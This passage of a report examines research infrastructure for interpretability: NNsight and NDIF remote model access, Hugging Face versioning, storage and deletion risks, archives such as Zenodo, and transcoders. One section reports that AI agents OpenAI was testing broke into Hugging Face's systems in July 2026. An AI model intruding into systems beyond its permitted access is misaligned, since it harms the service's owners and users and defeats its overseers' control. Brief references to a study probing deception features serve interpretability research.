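*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) surveyed which models interpretability researchers study. It started with the 411 works cited in a recent review of the field and dropped those from before 2019 and those with no experiments on existing open-weight transformer models (the type behind today's chatbots), which left 184 papers. For each, it recorded the largest model studied and that model's score on MMLU, a four-choice exam on school and professional subjects where guessing scores 25%.

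More capable open-weight models were available by February 2023, but in 60.6% of the surveyed papers since then, even the largest model scored below 40%. The gap in size also grew. The median newly released open-weight model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the research papers in 2019 and 2020, and 10.3 times as large in 2024.

Hardware is one reason to use large models remotely. The 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 takes 810 gigabytes of memory, or at least eleven H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A team that has the chips must also split the model across them and rewrite its experiment to run on the separate parts.

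But the survey can't show how much of the gap is due to hardware. Researchers also choose small models because experiments run faster on them, because Pythia has checkpoints, or because somebody has already trained SAEs for them, and NDIF can't remove those reasons. The two fellows' finding about feature 12,082, for example, depends on an SAE, and few SAEs exist for models of 70 billion parameters or more. A stranger could use NDIF to look for signs of deception in a much larger model, but would probably have to start with a simpler method such as a linear probe.

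### Changing three neurons from a laptop

In a short example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 the prompt "The truth is the" and increase the activations of three neurons in the MLP of its seventeenth layer. This reverses the meaning of what the model writes. For instance, it produces "lie" instead of "truth".

The researcher's laptop first downloads an outline of the model, which contains the names and sizes of its parts but none of the 16 gigabytes of weights. The researcher then writes a block of Python. One line sets neurons 394, 5,490 and 8,929 to 10 at the last token of the prompt, and another requests the model's output. The 2024 version of NNsight records these operations without running them. It can check them against the outline to catch some mistakes, such as lists of incompatible lengths, before the experiment uses any time on the supercomputer.

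At the end of the block, NNsight turns the recorded operations into an intervention graph, which describes the experiment as a network of connected steps. The researcher has marked the block with `remote=True`, so NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as a JSON text file. NDIF runs the prompt through the loaded model until it reaches the three neurons, overwrites their values and resumes the run.

NDIF returns only the output that the researcher asked to save. This output contains a score for each of about 128,000 possible next tokens at every position in the prompt, roughly a megabyte in total. The laptop picks the highest-scoring token at the last position and prints it. If the researcher had put the selection step inside the block, NDIF could have returned a single number.

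The intervention graph has a formal definition. The model's own computation is a graph with a set of values V, such as the activations at a layer, and a set of operations A, such as the layers themselves. The experiment is a second graph with values V′ and operations A′. Two kinds of connection join the graphs:

getters ⊆ V × A′

setters ⊆ V′ × A

A getter passes a value from the model to the experiment, and a setter passes a value from the experiment back to the model. In the example, a getter fetches the neurons, the experiment overwrites three of them, and a setter passes the result to the model's next step. Another getter fetches the final scores. The joined graph can't contain a loop. An experiment therefore can't use a value from layer 20 to change layer 5 in the same run, because layer 5 runs first.

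For a very large model, NDIF divides the weights among several chips and sends each chip the whole intervention graph. When the experiment needs a value that is spread across the chips, NDIF gathers the pieces, makes the change and divides the value again. The researcher doesn't have to write code for any of these steps. A team can develop its code on a small model and then use nearly the same code on the 405-billion-parameter one, although it has to find the relevant layers and neurons again. The same method works for experiments that need gradients and for training a probe on the remote model.

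### How much time it saves

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured what remote access saves by timing activation patching, a standard technique in which a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another. In one of their examples, the model completes sentences about which city the Louvre and the Colosseum are in. Copying one layer's activations from the end of the word "Colosseum" to the end of the word "Louvre" changes the model's answer for the Louvre from Paris to Rome.

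For the timing test, they patched a batch of 32 sentences in OPT, a family of models that Meta released in 2022. They compared running the experiment directly on a machine with four H100 chips to sending it to an NDIF server with the same kind of hardware. The table gives average times in seconds for five of the eight model sizes.

| OPT model | Set-up, direct | Set-up, NDIF | Patching, direct | Patching, NDIF |
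|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| 2.7B | 1.87 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| 6.7B | 3.47 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| 30B | 11.34 | 0.34 | 0.91 | 1.30 |
| 66B | 23.70 | 0.42 | 1.89 | 2.74 |

Set-up time grows almost in proportion to model size when researchers load the weights themselves, but stays below half a second when NDIF has already loaded them. Communication adds time to each request. The paper calls this added time roughly constant, though it was between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds for models up to 30 billion parameters and 0.85 seconds at 66 billion.

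The paper reports that NDIF becomes faster than the direct method at about 3 billion parameters. This is true for someone who loads a model, runs one batch and stops. The patching itself was slower through NDIF at every model size. With the 66-billion-parameter model, NDIF saves 23 seconds at the start but loses 0.85 seconds on each batch, so the direct method catches up after about 27 batches. A thousand batches would take 32 minutes directly and 46 minutes through NDIF. Researchers can reduce this difference by combining many runs into one request, called a session in NNsight.

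Most outsiders don't have four H100 chips, so their choice is between running a slightly slower experiment remotely and not running it at all.

In Petals, an earlier project, volunteers each host a few layers of a large model on their own machines, and the activations travel from one machine to the next. To change activations partway through the model, a researcher has to download them, edit them and upload them again. For a model with 4,096 activations per token, a batch of 32 sentences of 20 tokens each comes to about 5 megabytes in each direction. NDIF runs the edit on the machines that host the model, so the researcher can download only the final measurement, which might be 32 numbers.

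Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared private copies of NDIF and Petals on one server, with a network speed of about 60 megabytes per second. The two performed about equally well at running a model normally, but NDIF was much faster at patching. This is a fair test of the two designs for interpretability work, though Petals was mainly meant for ordinary use of large models. A real Petals network would have had many machines with connections of varying speed, so the test may have overstated Petals' performance.

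### Many users, one copy of the model

Anthropic has an internal system called Garçon that also gives its researchers remote access to the insides of large models. Garçon lets them attach any code they like to a model. One person's code could interfere with another's results, so each user needs a separate copy of the model. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, each user would need at least eleven H100 chips.

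In the 2024 design, NDIF avoided this by accepting only intervention graphs, which consist of known operations. It attached a user's changes to the model for a single run and then removed them, and users couldn't edit the shared weights directly. Users also needed permission from the model's developer, because NNsight had to fetch the model's outline from Hugging Face, where developers control who has access.

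The team has since relaxed the restriction on code. When it pre-released NNsight 0.5 in June 2025, NDIF (2025) advertised that users could run any code inside the block. This makes experiments easier to write, but it also means the 2024 argument for safe sharing no longer covers the current system. NDIF now has to isolate users from one another in some other way, and the paper's tests can't show how well that works.

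Sharing a model also creates queues. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated up to 100 people using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at once on a single graphics card. The typical wait rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, because the system handled requests one at a time, and waits also became less predictable. Each simulated request had a prompt of at most 24 words and saved the output of one layer. Real experiments are often much bigger, so a few busy users could cause longer delays than those in the simulation. The team planned to process several users' requests together in one run of the model.

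### Does a saved graph make an experiment reproducible?

The paper claims that intervention graphs make research more reproducible because a researcher can save the graph as a file, track changes to it and send it to another machine. This claim has some merit, since someone repeating an experiment on a 405-billion-parameter model would normally have to recreate the original team's hardware and software. With NDIF, everyone uses the same infrastructure, and the experiment is a small separate file.

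The graph also records details that papers often omit. If the two fellows had run their deception study this way, the file would show which layer they read, which token they measured the feature at, and how much they weakened it.

But the file would not contain the whole study. The graph refers to the parts of a model by name and doesn't include the weights. NDIF's status function defaults to the version called "main", which on Hugging Face normally means the latest files, and a developer can replace those. The SAE would be missing too, unless the fellows had included the few dozen kilobytes that define their one feature. The graph also can't show which prompts they discarded, or how many features they examined before choosing feature 12,082.

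The saved graph also omits anything that happens outside the block. In the example with three neurons, the laptop picks the most likely word after the results arrive, so rerunning the graph would reproduce the scores but not the answer "lie".

The file format has been a problem too. NNsight originally built its graph with proxies, placeholders for values that the model hasn't computed yet. Every operation on a proxy added a step to the graph. The team dropped proxies in version 0.5, and NNsight now extracts the Python code in the block and runs it alongside the model. A graph saved in 2024 would therefore probably work only with the 2024 software. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues based their claim about reproducibility on the design and did not test whether an outsider could rerun a saved graph.

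The change may still help in the long run, because a person or an AI agent can translate a short piece of Python for a newer library much more easily than a list of numbered operations.

### Does code from 2024 still run?

NNsight has changed often. Version 0.4 came out in February 2025, version 0.5 later that year, and version 0.8.4 in November 2026. NDIF's *Releases* (2026) lists ten releases between 29 September 2025 and 13 January 2026. The breaking changes it announces in that period are small. For example, one release removed a connection setting and changed how users enter the service's address, which affects only scripts that set these themselves.

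According to NDIF's current *nnsight* package page, researchers still open a block with a prompt, edit values by assigning to them, save what they need and add `remote=True` to run the experiment on NDIF. The examples there now use `TransformersModel` to load language models, whereas the 2024 paper used `LanguageModel`. The three-neuron example would probably need at most a few small changes to run today.

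Other scripts could fail without an error message. In the 2024 paper's Llama examples, a layer's output contains several items, and researchers write `output[0]` to get the first, which holds the activations for the whole batch. The current page shows that a GPT-2 layer now returns the activations directly, so `output[0]` gives only those for the first prompt. If Llama layers now behave the same way, the old patching script for the Louvre would stop with an error, because it then tries to read the second prompt's activations. But a script that only saves `output[0]` would run and save only the first prompt's activations. A stranger might then publish a failed replication caused by an indexing mistake.

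This change may come from outside NDIF. NNsight loads most language models through Hugging Face's Transformers library, which has its own release schedule. Version 5 came out in January 2026, and its release notes, *pypi transformers 5.0.0*, include a section on backwards-incompatible changes. An author who records only the NNsight version therefore omits some of the information needed to rerun the code.

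For experiments on a researcher's own machine, the usual remedy is to install the old versions of both libraries. This may not work with the remote service, because an old copy of NNsight would send a graph in the 2024 format to a server built for the newer one. Someone rerunning a large experiment may therefore have to update the code.

AI agents should be good at this kind of update, and NDIF has made it easier for them. It offers instructions for Claude Code and Codex, and in January 2026 it added a guide for AI agents, about 1,800 lines long, that includes common mistakes to avoid. But to catch a script that uses the wrong activations without raising an error, an agent would need some of the original results for comparison.

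### Models that stay loaded and models on demand

NDIF was originally built to provide preloaded models, which limited researchers to those the team had chosen. In September 2025, NDIF invited researchers to join a pilot for "hot-swapping", in which the service loads a model on request. NDIF aimed to let users run any model on Hugging Face and specifically mentioned checkpoints in the invitation. It now advertises on-demand models, including checkpoints, on its home page.

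This could be very useful with a suite like Pythia, because a researcher could study every checkpoint without downloading terabytes of files. But unlike with preloading, the first user of a large model has to wait while NDIF loads it, and possibly while it downloads the files from Hugging Face. These waits would slow down someone who needs 154 checkpoints in sequence more than someone who sends many requests to the same model.

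NDIF's home page features Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, EleutherAI's GPT-J from 2021 and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. NDIF's *Get Started* also mentions other sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models, and directs people to a status page for the full list. None of the featured models is newer than August 2025, so they don't suit research on the latest systems. Someone outside the original team who is trying to rerun a 2024 paper will find the older models more useful.

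Since October 2025, NDIF has also had a website called Workbench, where people can run some experiments on its models without writing code. Like Neuronpedia's live tests, it is useful for a quick check before a full rerun.

Less evidence is available about reliability, and NDIF doesn't appear to publish figures on downtime or waiting times. NNsight shows users whether a request is queued, running or finished, and a script can check whether a model is loaded before sending anything. In January 2026, the developers fixed a fault that made these checks fail when the server didn't report a model's version. The same release added tests of remote execution but limited the automatic test runs to two other files to save time. A change that broke the remote service could therefore have passed the automatic tests. People with a deadline should probably allow time for an outage.

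### Who uses the library and who needs the service

NDIF claims more than 1,000 research citations and more than 100 universities and laboratories. Neither number measures how many studies depended on the supercomputer. A paper may cite NDIF only as related work, and many people who use NNsight run it on their own hardware. Neuronpedia did this for several models until it built its own engine. In *The Fabric*, NDIF asks authors to get in touch when they publish work using "NNsight or NDIF resources", so even a list of confirmed users would include both people who used the supercomputer and people who only ran NNsight on their own hardware.

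The NNsight library could remain usable even if the NDIF service closed. A study that used NNsight on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 needs only a good graphics card and the right software versions, so it would be about as easy to rerun as before. For a study of the 405-billion-parameter model, most outsiders would lose the only hardware they could use to rerun it. Readers can usually tell which kind of study they have from the size of the model and whether the code contains `remote=True`.

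ARBOR, a collaboration between several laboratories on how reasoning models work, started in February 2025. For its launch, NDIF hosted versions of DeepSeek R1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and made them available to everyone. Many participants could have run the smaller model themselves, but few could have run the larger one.

NDIF has also applied its tools to other people's results. In July 2025 it published a notebook that walks through the main figures of *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, a paper by an outside researcher, and it then announced a series of similar tutorials. These are more useful to an outsider than a citation, because they provide a working version of the experiment to start from. However, the team changes NNsight often and has to keep the tutorials up to date.

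The best test of NDIF's effect would be to repeat the 2024 survey and see whether more researchers now study large models. An increase wouldn't prove that NDIF caused it, since hardware has also improved, but it would be more informative than citation counts.

NDIF also reserves its NSF-funded computing for educational and research users with an affiliation or collaborator in the United States, though anyone in the world can use NNsight. NDIF elsewhere describes all its models as open for public use and offers a free access key, so the rule may be looser in practice. Researchers without a US connection should check whether they qualify before planning a project around the service.

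### Funding until April 2028

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for most of this. In 2024 the NSF announced a grant of $9 million to Northeastern University for NDIF. The formal arrangement is a cooperative agreement from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a page based on federal spending records. By August 2025 the government had obligated $6,191,643, up from $1,609,400 at the start. (An obligation is a legal commitment to pay, and the university may not have spent the money yet.)

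The government had therefore committed 69% of the announced sum about a third of the way into the four-year agreement. This is reassuring for the period up to 2028, though the remaining $2.8 million was not yet guaranteed. The full grant averages $2.25 million a year, nine times what Lin requested for a year of Neuronpedia.

NSF funding supports a more stable organisation than a single founder could provide. NDIF lists five professors who lead the project, three software engineers, an outreach manager and an outside advisory board of eleven. If one engineer leaves, two others still know the system. NDIF runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois that is also part of NSF's research computing. NDIF therefore depends on a second institution, but both rely on NSF.

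Neither NSF's announcement nor NDIF's description of itself mentions funding after April 2028. One possible source of computing power is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal programme that gives researchers access to AI hardware, data and software. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* includes NDIF among the projects that use NAIRR resources and describes a move from a pilot to a permanent national service. This doesn't commit NSF to supporting NDIF, which would still need money for engineers' salaries even if its computing power were free.

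David Bau, who directs NDIF, planned from the beginning for a network of several providers that would all accept the same kind of experiment. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) describes the NSF service as a pilot for that network. Some providers could host private models. A company would let outsiders examine its model's activations but limit how much data they could download, so that copying the weights would take months or years. With such a network, the end of one grant would matter much less, because researchers could send their experiments to another provider.

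Two years later, NDIF's home page still listed only open-weight models, and the only source of computing power it listed was Delta. The server software is free, so another university could set up its own NDIF. To offer Llama 3.1 405B, it would need at least eleven H100 chips and someone to maintain them.

### NDIF's record on the five conditions

NDIF's main contribution is compute, giving outside researchers free use of hardware that most universities can't offer for as long as the funding lasts and wait times are tolerable. After that, anyone with a large enough machine can still run the same experiments by removing `remote=True`, so a finding that used NDIF is more likely to remain reproducible than one that used a company's private model.

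NDIF runs copies of models that others publish, mostly on Hugging Face, and doesn't promise to preserve a version the developer has withdrawn, so the model used in a study may become unavailable. Authors can reduce this risk by recording the model's exact revision, which Hugging Face identifies with a long code, as well as its name.

NDIF does not archive the other artifacts either. If the fellows had trained a probe for deception on a 70-billion-parameter model, NDIF would have sent the finished probe back to one of their laptops, and the stranger would have needed the fellows to upload it somewhere.

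The code is short and readable, but authors should also record the NNsight and Transformers versions they used and publish some of the numbers NDIF returned. For the deception study, the fellows could save the feature's activation on ten of their prompts, which would take less than a kilobyte. Anyone who got different numbers from the same prompts would then know to check for a software problem before testing new kinds of lies.

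## Who stores the files: Hugging Face and the closure of Papers with Code

One company, Hugging Face, stores most of the files discussed so far, including the Pythia checkpoints, the Gemma Scope SAEs and the tokenised copies of the Pile. SAELens downloads SAEs from Hugging Face, NDIF gets most of its models there, and Neuronpedia's dashboards list weights files stored there. According to NVIDIA, which has agreed to buy the company, people use it to share more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. If Hugging Face removed a model, Neuronpedia and NDIF might continue running copies they had already loaded, but the public could no longer download it.

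### How a repository keeps old versions

Each model on Hugging Face has a repository, a folder whose history is kept by Git, the program most programmers use to track changes to code. Whenever the owner changes something, Git saves a snapshot of the whole folder, called a commit, and calculates a 40-character identifier from its contents and history. A branch is a name that points to the latest commit in a series. The default branch, "main", moves forward with every new commit.

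Model weights are too big for Git to handle well. Hugging Face's *Xet* explains that the company therefore combines Git with a separate storage system. The Git history contains a short text file, called a pointer, in place of each large file. The pointer gives the large file's size and its SHA-256 checksum, which would almost certainly be different if a single bit of that file changed.

An example in Hugging Face's *Storage limits* shows why the checksum matters. Someone added a weights file to a model in November 2022 and replaced it in April 2024. Both versions have the same name and are 440,449,768 bytes long, so only the checksum shows that they differ. According to the commit message, the change only renamed some parts of the model, so the weights were probably identical, though a script that looked for the old names could have failed. The owner could have uploaded retrained weights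 the same way.

A script that requests a model by name gets whatever is on "main" that day. A researcher can get a fixed version by setting `revision` to that version's commit identifier, which is known as pinning.

| What the paper records | What a stranger gets two years later |
|---|---|
| Model name | The latest files on "main" |
| Name and branch | The latest files on that branch |
| Name and commit identifier | The original files, or an error |
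| SHA-256 checksum of the weights | Nothing to download, but a way to confirm that a copy found elsewhere is the right one |

Pythia shows why a branch name isn't enough to pin a model's weights. EleutherAI keeps each checkpoint on its own branch, with names such as "step3000", which users load with `revision="step3000"`. Once EleutherAI replaces the corrupt files of its standard 2.8-billion-parameter model, the same line will load different weights. Someone trying to explain an odd result from 2024 would then need the commit identifier to get the corrupt files.

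Pinning also reveals some changes that would otherwise go unnoticed, such as EleutherAI's reuse of the old Pythia names for its retrained models in 2023. If the new models had new repositories, as the renaming suggests, a pinned script would have stopped with an error because the pinned commit no longer existed under that name. The researcher would then have spent an hour finding the v0 copy.

Undocumented changes seem to be common. In *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) studied 52,227 language models and found that about 41% of the changes to weights files were not reflected in the model's version name or documentation. Many of these changes may have been as harmless as the renaming in the example, and the figure doesn't measure how many models disappear altogether. Still, someone who has only a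 model's name can't assume that its files are the ones the original researchers used.

### What an owner can delete

A commit identifier is only useful while Hugging Face still has the commit. According to the company's guide for programmers, owners can delete a repository, rename it or change who can see it. They can also delete one large file and leave its pointer in the history, and anyone who then requests that version gets an error.

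A command called "super-squash" reduces a repository's whole history to a single commit and permanently removes old versions of the large files. Hugging Face suggests it to people who need to reclaim storage from versions they no longer use. An owner who is short of space therefore has a reason to delete the pinned versions that old papers rely on. The current model would still load, so the owner might never learn that someone else's script had stopped working.

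Some owners also restrict access by gating a repository, which requires people to share their contact details and accept the owner's conditions before they can download the files. The owner can let Hugging Face approve requests automatically or review each one by hand. Manual approval is a sensible precaution for a model trained to deceive, like the one the two fellows in the invented case might have made. But if both fellows had left research, nobody would approve requests, and the model would be as inaccessible as if they had deleted it.

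A digital object identifier (DOI), the permanent reference number that journals give to papers, offers some protection against deletion by the owner. Hugging Face's *Introducing DOI* (2022) announced that owners could create one for a model or dataset from its settings page. In *Delete a repository with DOI*, a thread on the company's forum, a user who had created one by accident learned that only staff could remove the repository. Support had not answered the user's two emails, and the user finally solved the problem through Hugging Face's Discord chat.

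A DOI stops an owner from deleting a repository on impulse, but Hugging Face can still remove it. DataCite, one of the agencies that register DOIs, states in *DOI Persistence* that DOIs can't be deleted. This rule applies to the identifier, which can outlast the file it points to.

Permanence can also cause legal trouble. *Is there a way to delete/hide a published Dataset with assigned DOI?* describes an organisation that combined several freely licensed datasets, published the result and gave it a DOI. If the owner of one source later forbids reuse, the organisation can neither delete its dataset nor make it private. The Pile raised a similar conflict, and EleutherAI could hardly have promised to keep every copy online permanently. The fellows would have less to worry about if they had trained the SAE themselves. Adding a DOI would take a few clicks and prevent either of them from deleting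 the SAE while tidying up later.

### Free storage and its limits

Hugging Face has changed its storage rules several times. In December 2024, co-founder Julien Chaumond, posting as julien-c (2024), wrote that public storage was free and "(unless blatant abuse) unlimited". An apparently older version of Hugging Face's *Storage limits* offered free accounts "best-effort" storage, usually up to 5 terabytes for impactful work. The current version still offers best-effort storage but omits the 5-terabyte figure and directs people who need substantial space to a paid plan. Since February 2026, paying customers have been able to buy extra public storage from $12 per terabyte per month, according to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026).

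Hugging Face has added some restrictions, but it has also raised its maximum file size from 50 to 500 gigabytes. Its prices are modest. At $12 per terabyte per month, storing Pythia's 15 terabytes would cost $180 a month.

For a two-person team, who pays for storage after the fellowship matters more than how much it costs. An SAE with 16,000 features for an 8-billion-parameter model takes about half a gigabyte, which is within the "first few gigabytes" that free users can upload without concern. A retrained copy of the model takes 16 gigabytes, and 154 checkpoints of it would take about 2.5 terabytes. A team that bought storage for those checkpoints would have to keep its subscription, and it is unclear from the published rules what happens to files above the limit if the team stops paying.

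Hugging Face offers storage grants for open-source work that a paid plan can't cover, but applicants need evidence of impact such as downloads, likes or citations. A well-known suite with an active owner can meet this requirement much more easily than an orphaned result, which is unlikely to have much of this evidence or anyone to apply for the grant, even if someone will need its files in three years.

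### Nvidia's purchase

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to a staff retention programme. The purchase had not closed by 4 December, when EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the companies still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators approved. Shivam's *AI in 2026* gives the same schedule.

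Approval of the purchase is uncertain. According to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, the US Department of Justice has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a "fundamental distribution point for AI", though the department may not take any action.

In the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would remain an open platform for models from every developer, would continue to support other companies' chips, and would not require users to have Nvidia's hardware. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks these commitments, lists a fourth, that people will be able to keep uploading and downloading the models and datasets they choose. It notes that the promise not to require Nvidia's hardware is the only one of the four missing from Nvidia's filing with the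 US financial regulator.

These promises respond to fears about competition. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) raises the question of whether Nvidia will steer developers towards its own products, and points out that Nvidia will learn which models and datasets are becoming popular. Someone with an old SAE on Hugging Face worries instead about whether the file will still be there in 2030. None of the four promises covers how long Hugging Face will keep files that few people download, or how much storage will remain free. Nvidia could honour all four and still start deleting files that nobody has opened for five years.

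There is no sign that Nvidia plans to delete old models. Storage is a trivial expense for a company of its size, and deleting them would annoy the developers it is paying to reach. Hugging Face had already changed its rules while independent and could have done so again. The main effect of the purchase is that a much larger company will make the decision, and research archives are a very small part of its business.

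### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. Researchers who rely on files stored there most need to know whether the agents changed any of them.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, states that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that people host on the site). The company also verified that its own published software packages were clean.

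Hugging Face made a weaker claim about models and datasets than about the software packages, since finding no evidence of a change is different from checking every file. With millions of repositories, the company probably could not have said more within days. A researcher who had recorded an SAE's SHA-256 checksum before July could check that file in a minute by downloading it and recalculating the checksum, but one who had recorded only the SAE's name would have to rely on Hugging Face's statement.

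### Papers with Code

Papers with Code was a free website that linked machine-learning papers to the code behind them. It began in 2018 as an independent project and joined Facebook's AI division (now part of Meta) at the end of 2019. Its founders said at the time it would stay free and open. Meta closed it in July 2025.

Papers with Code listed the available code for each paper and distinguished the authors' version from other people's. This was especially helpful for orphaned results, because an outsider's version may still run when the original doesn't. The site also had leaderboards showing which methods scored best on thousands of benchmarks, and pages describing datasets and methods. Anyone could add to the site or correct it. For several years it hosted the web pages of the ML Reproducibility Challenge, in which volunteers tried to repeat published results.

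Meta doesn't appear to have warned users publicly before Papers with Code closed. In late July 2025, visitors to the site got errors, and then its address redirected them elsewhere. At about the same time, Hugging Face, in partnership with Meta, launched a successor page called Trending Papers. It shows which papers are attracting attention and links to their code, but it didn't take over the full set of leaderboards from Papers with Code.

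Much of the data survived because Papers with Code had long offered it as free bulk downloads, under a licence that let anyone republish it. The downloads included paper abstracts, links between papers and code, benchmark results, and descriptions of methods and datasets. Hugging Face now hosts an archived copy. The closure did not put the code at risk, because Papers with Code only linked to repositories on GitHub and other sites. If Neuronpedia closed, its exports and licence would make it possible to save its data in a similar way.

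Nobody now adds new results to the archived Papers with Code tables or corrects the old ones, and links in papers and project descriptions to individual pages on the site no longer lead to the cited content. Someone with programming skills can still search the archive for a paper from 2022 and find an outsider's implementation, but a student who would have opened the page in a browser may not know that the archive exists.

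Meta could easily have afforded to keep Papers with Code running, so money alone doesn't explain the closure. Meta also kept the original assurance in a literal sense, because the site was free and open until it closed. The rescue moved the data from Meta's servers to Hugging Face's. Nvidia is now buying Hugging Face and has made a similar promise that it will remain open.

### Distill and OpenAI Microscope

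Distill, an online journal, was one of the best-known publications in interpretability. Its articles let readers explore a network's neurons with interactive diagrams. Its volunteer editors stopped publishing in July 2021 because they were burned out, but they left the articles online.

Some of those articles depend on other services. The Circuits series, by a team at OpenAI, explains how individual neurons in an image-recognition network detect curves, dog heads and other shapes. Its articles link to OpenAI Microscope, a website opened in April 2020 that shows what activates the neurons in eight such networks. The links are useful only as long as OpenAI maintains the site, and few people still study the models it covers.

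The code has aged worse than the text. Many Distill articles came with notebooks that readers could run in Google's free Colab service, using a library called Lucid. Lucid requires TensorFlow 1, which Colab stopped supporting in 2022, so the notebooks no longer run there as written. An outside programmer had already released Lucent, a version of Lucid for PyTorch, the library most researchers now use. The weights of the main network in the Circuits series are also widely available, so people outside the team can still produce new pictures of its neurons and check many of the team's claims.

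### Zenodo and Software Heritage

Some services exist to keep research files for a long time. One is Zenodo, which opened in 2013 and belongs to CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. It accepts files from researchers in any field for free and gives each upload a DOI. After publication, the author can correct the description but normally can't replace the files, so a revised SAE becomes a new version with its own DOI while the old one stays available. If Zenodo has to withdraw a file, for legal reasons for instance, the DOI leads to a page that records the withdrawal.

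Zenodo's policy is to keep files for as long as the repository exists, which it ties to the lifetime of CERN. CERN has research planned for at least the next twenty years. If Zenodo had to close, it would try to move everything to other archives. No one can guarantee that this would work, but it is considerably more than Hugging Face offers. CERN is also harder to sell than Hugging Face because it is funded by governments.

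Zenodo's main restriction is size. A record normally holds at most 50 gigabytes in up to 100 files. The table shows how many records some collections in this field would need, assuming four bytes per number for SAEs and two for models.

| Collection | Approximate size | Zenodo records |
|---|---|---|
| One SAE with 16,000 features for an 8-billion-parameter model | 0.5 GB | 1 |
| A retrained copy of that model | 16 GB | 1 |
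| All 154 checkpoints of one 70-million-parameter Pythia model | 22 GB | 1 |
| One SAE with 131,000 features for each of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers | 158 GB | 4 |
| All of Gemma Scope 2 | Over 4 TB | Over 80 |
| All sixteen Pythia models with their checkpoints | 15 TB | 300 |

Zenodo can raise the limit for one record to 200 gigabytes on request, which would be enough for the SAEs in the fourth row. A full release like Gemma Scope 2 is too large for this to be practical. Large suites will probably stay on Hugging Face or move to a university with its own storage, but they have the most users, so somebody is more likely to have kept a copy. The small files that a two-person team produces are more likely to disappear, and almost all of them would fit into one free record.

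Software Heritage does a similar job for source code. Inria, the French computer-science institute, started it in 2016 to collect all publicly available code. It regularly copies repositories from GitHub and other hosts without being asked, and anyone can also request that it save a particular repository. Before the code host Bitbucket deleted repositories in an older format in 2020, Software Heritage helped save about a quarter of a million of them.

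Software Heritage calculates its identifiers from the content itself, much as Git does. Anyone who finds a copy of the code can therefore check that it matches the version a paper cites, even if the original host has gone. But Software Heritage isn't meant for model weights. If a repository keeps its weights in separate storage, the archive would normally save only the pointers to them. A pointer can't replace a lost SAE, but its checksum would let someone confirm that a surviving copy is the right file.

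The two fellows could protect most of their study in an afternoon by asking Software Heritage to save their code and uploading the SAE, the prompts and the labels to Zenodo. A second copy of the SAE on Hugging Face would let SAELens users load it without extra work. If the fellows had studied another company's model, they might not have the right to republish its weights, so they should at least record the commit identifier and checksum of the version they used.

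## Three results followed through the infrastructure

A file can stay on a reliable host for years without anyone building on it. To see how reuse works in practice, this section follows three results from first publication to late 2026 and notes what each group took from the one before. Transcoders led to a widely used public tool. OpenAI's "persona" features come from a model that outsiders can't inspect, so other researchers had to look for them elsewhere. Two early sets of SAEs have stayed on Neuronpedia without their authors' names.

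### Transcoders begin as a fellowship project

An SAE can show which features are present before an MLP and which are present after it, but not how the first set produced the second. Thousands of neurons lie in between, and each applies its own nonlinear step. A transcoder replaces them with a few readable features by predicting the MLP's output directly from its input x:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

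TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and z holds the features' activations. Training minimises

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ × (sum of the activations in z)

The first term distinguishes a transcoder from an SAE, which learns to reconstruct its own input. The second term keeps most features inactive.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders for GPT-2 Small and for Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They judged 41 of 50 random features from a transcoder to be interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 from an SAE. A gap of three could easily be chance, so the comparison shows only that transcoder features are about as interpretable as SAE features.

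Their real advantage is in tracing. The effect of an earlier feature on a later one, through the direct path between them, is

effect = (activation of the earlier feature) × (its decoder direction · the later feature's encoder direction)

The second factor depends only on the weights, so it is the same on every prompt. If it is 0.6 and the earlier feature's activation is 2, the earlier feature adds 1.2 to the later one's score. On another prompt the activation might be 5, and the earlier feature would add 3. A researcher can therefore separate how two features are connected in general from what happened on one prompt.

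Dunefsky and colleagues used this to re-examine a known behaviour of GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence that says a war lasted from 1732 to "17" and stops there, the model assigns higher probability to endings above 32. Michael Hanna and two colleagues had described the parts of the model responsible for this in 2023, and the transcoders broke those parts down into features.

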